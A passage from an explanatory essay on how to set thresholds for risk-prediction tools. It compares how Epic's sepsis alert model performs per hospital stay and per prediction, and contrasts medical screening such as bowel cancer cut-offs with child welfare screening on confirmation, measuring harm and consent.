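With one threshold for everyone, the classifier missed almost two thirds of sepsis cases in young adults and raised alerts for a third of older patients who did not have sepsis. This is not necessarily a fault, because if the scores reflect real differences in risk, treating equal risks equally will produce unequal recall. But hospitals should decide whether they want that before they accept a single threshold by default.

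Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the model on each prediction instead of each hospital stay. At each hour, they checked whether a patient who had scored 25 or more in the past two hours would develop sepsis in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. Many hospitals silence alerts for eight hours after each one, so an early false alert could suppress a later correct one. With alerts silenced this way, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

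The figures per stay look better partly because of how researchers calculate them. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues counted only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which leaves out false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis, so they had fewer chances to set off a false alert. The adjusted models that Wong and colleagues tested did better per prediction, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, but the models' precision was still only 2% to 4%.

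Nurses and doctors handle alerts one at a time, so precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the better guide to their workload. Precision also affects how well the model works, because staff who see 24 false alerts for each correct one may stop responding. A false alarm then does more harm than the few minutes it takes to check, so a hospital should treat a missed case as equal to fewer false alarms than it otherwise would.

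Epic presents a threshold of 25 as a starting point, and hospitals choose their own after local tests. The danger is that hospitals skip these tests, and Wong and colleagues describe skipping them as common with sepsis tools. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A supplier can't choose the right threshold for all of them because the choice depends on each hospital's patients, staff and existing care.

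### How medical thresholds differ from child welfare thresholds

The biggest advantage of cancer screening over child welfare screening is that it has a confirmatory test. A colonoscopy or biopsy can show within weeks whether a flagged person has cancer, and the answer rarely depends on the screening result. England could therefore estimate the yield of a lower cut-off by examining people whose results fell just below the old one. A child welfare investigation is less decisive, since two caseworkers may reach different conclusions about the same home.

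Some medical outcomes cannot be confirmed by a test, such as whether someone would have died by suicide in the next month. Wong and colleagues count a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so their definition excludes cases that no one suspected. This outcome, like removal from home, depends partly on what professionals did, and recall could look high because the model and the staff miss the same patients.

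The harms of a false alarm are also better measured in medicine than in child welfare. Whyte and Sun estimate that, at a cut-off of 80, about one examination in 900 perforates the bowel. The National Screening Committee can combine such injuries with cancers and deaths in a single unit, the quality-adjusted life year, which counts both length and quality of life. None of the child welfare evaluations gives a comparable figure for the harm of an unnecessary investigation, so an agency that sets a cost ratio has to rely much more on judgement.

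Patients can also usually refuse screening or follow-up. Whyte and Sun estimate that about a third of the people invited to bowel screening don't return a usable response, and about a quarter of those with a positive result don't have the follow-up examination. If those who decline have the same risk as everyone else, even a perfect test would find only about half of the cancers among the people invited. Being able to refuse lowers recall, but it also protects people for whom the programme's threshold is wrong, because someone who fears a colonoscopy more than a small risk of cancer can decline it.

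A family can't decline an investigation in the same way. (Consent is incomplete in medicine as well. REACH VET scores every patient's records each month, and hospital patients rarely choose whether a sepsis model watches them, although veterans can turn down the help that follows a flag.)

Child welfare agencies could still copy England's practice of estimating the consequences of several cut-offs before choosing one. A table for a screening tool would show, for each cut-off, how many families the agency would investigate, how many additional children it would expect to find in danger and how many more caseworkers it would need. To fill in the table, the agency would first have to investigate a sample of the reports it normally closes.
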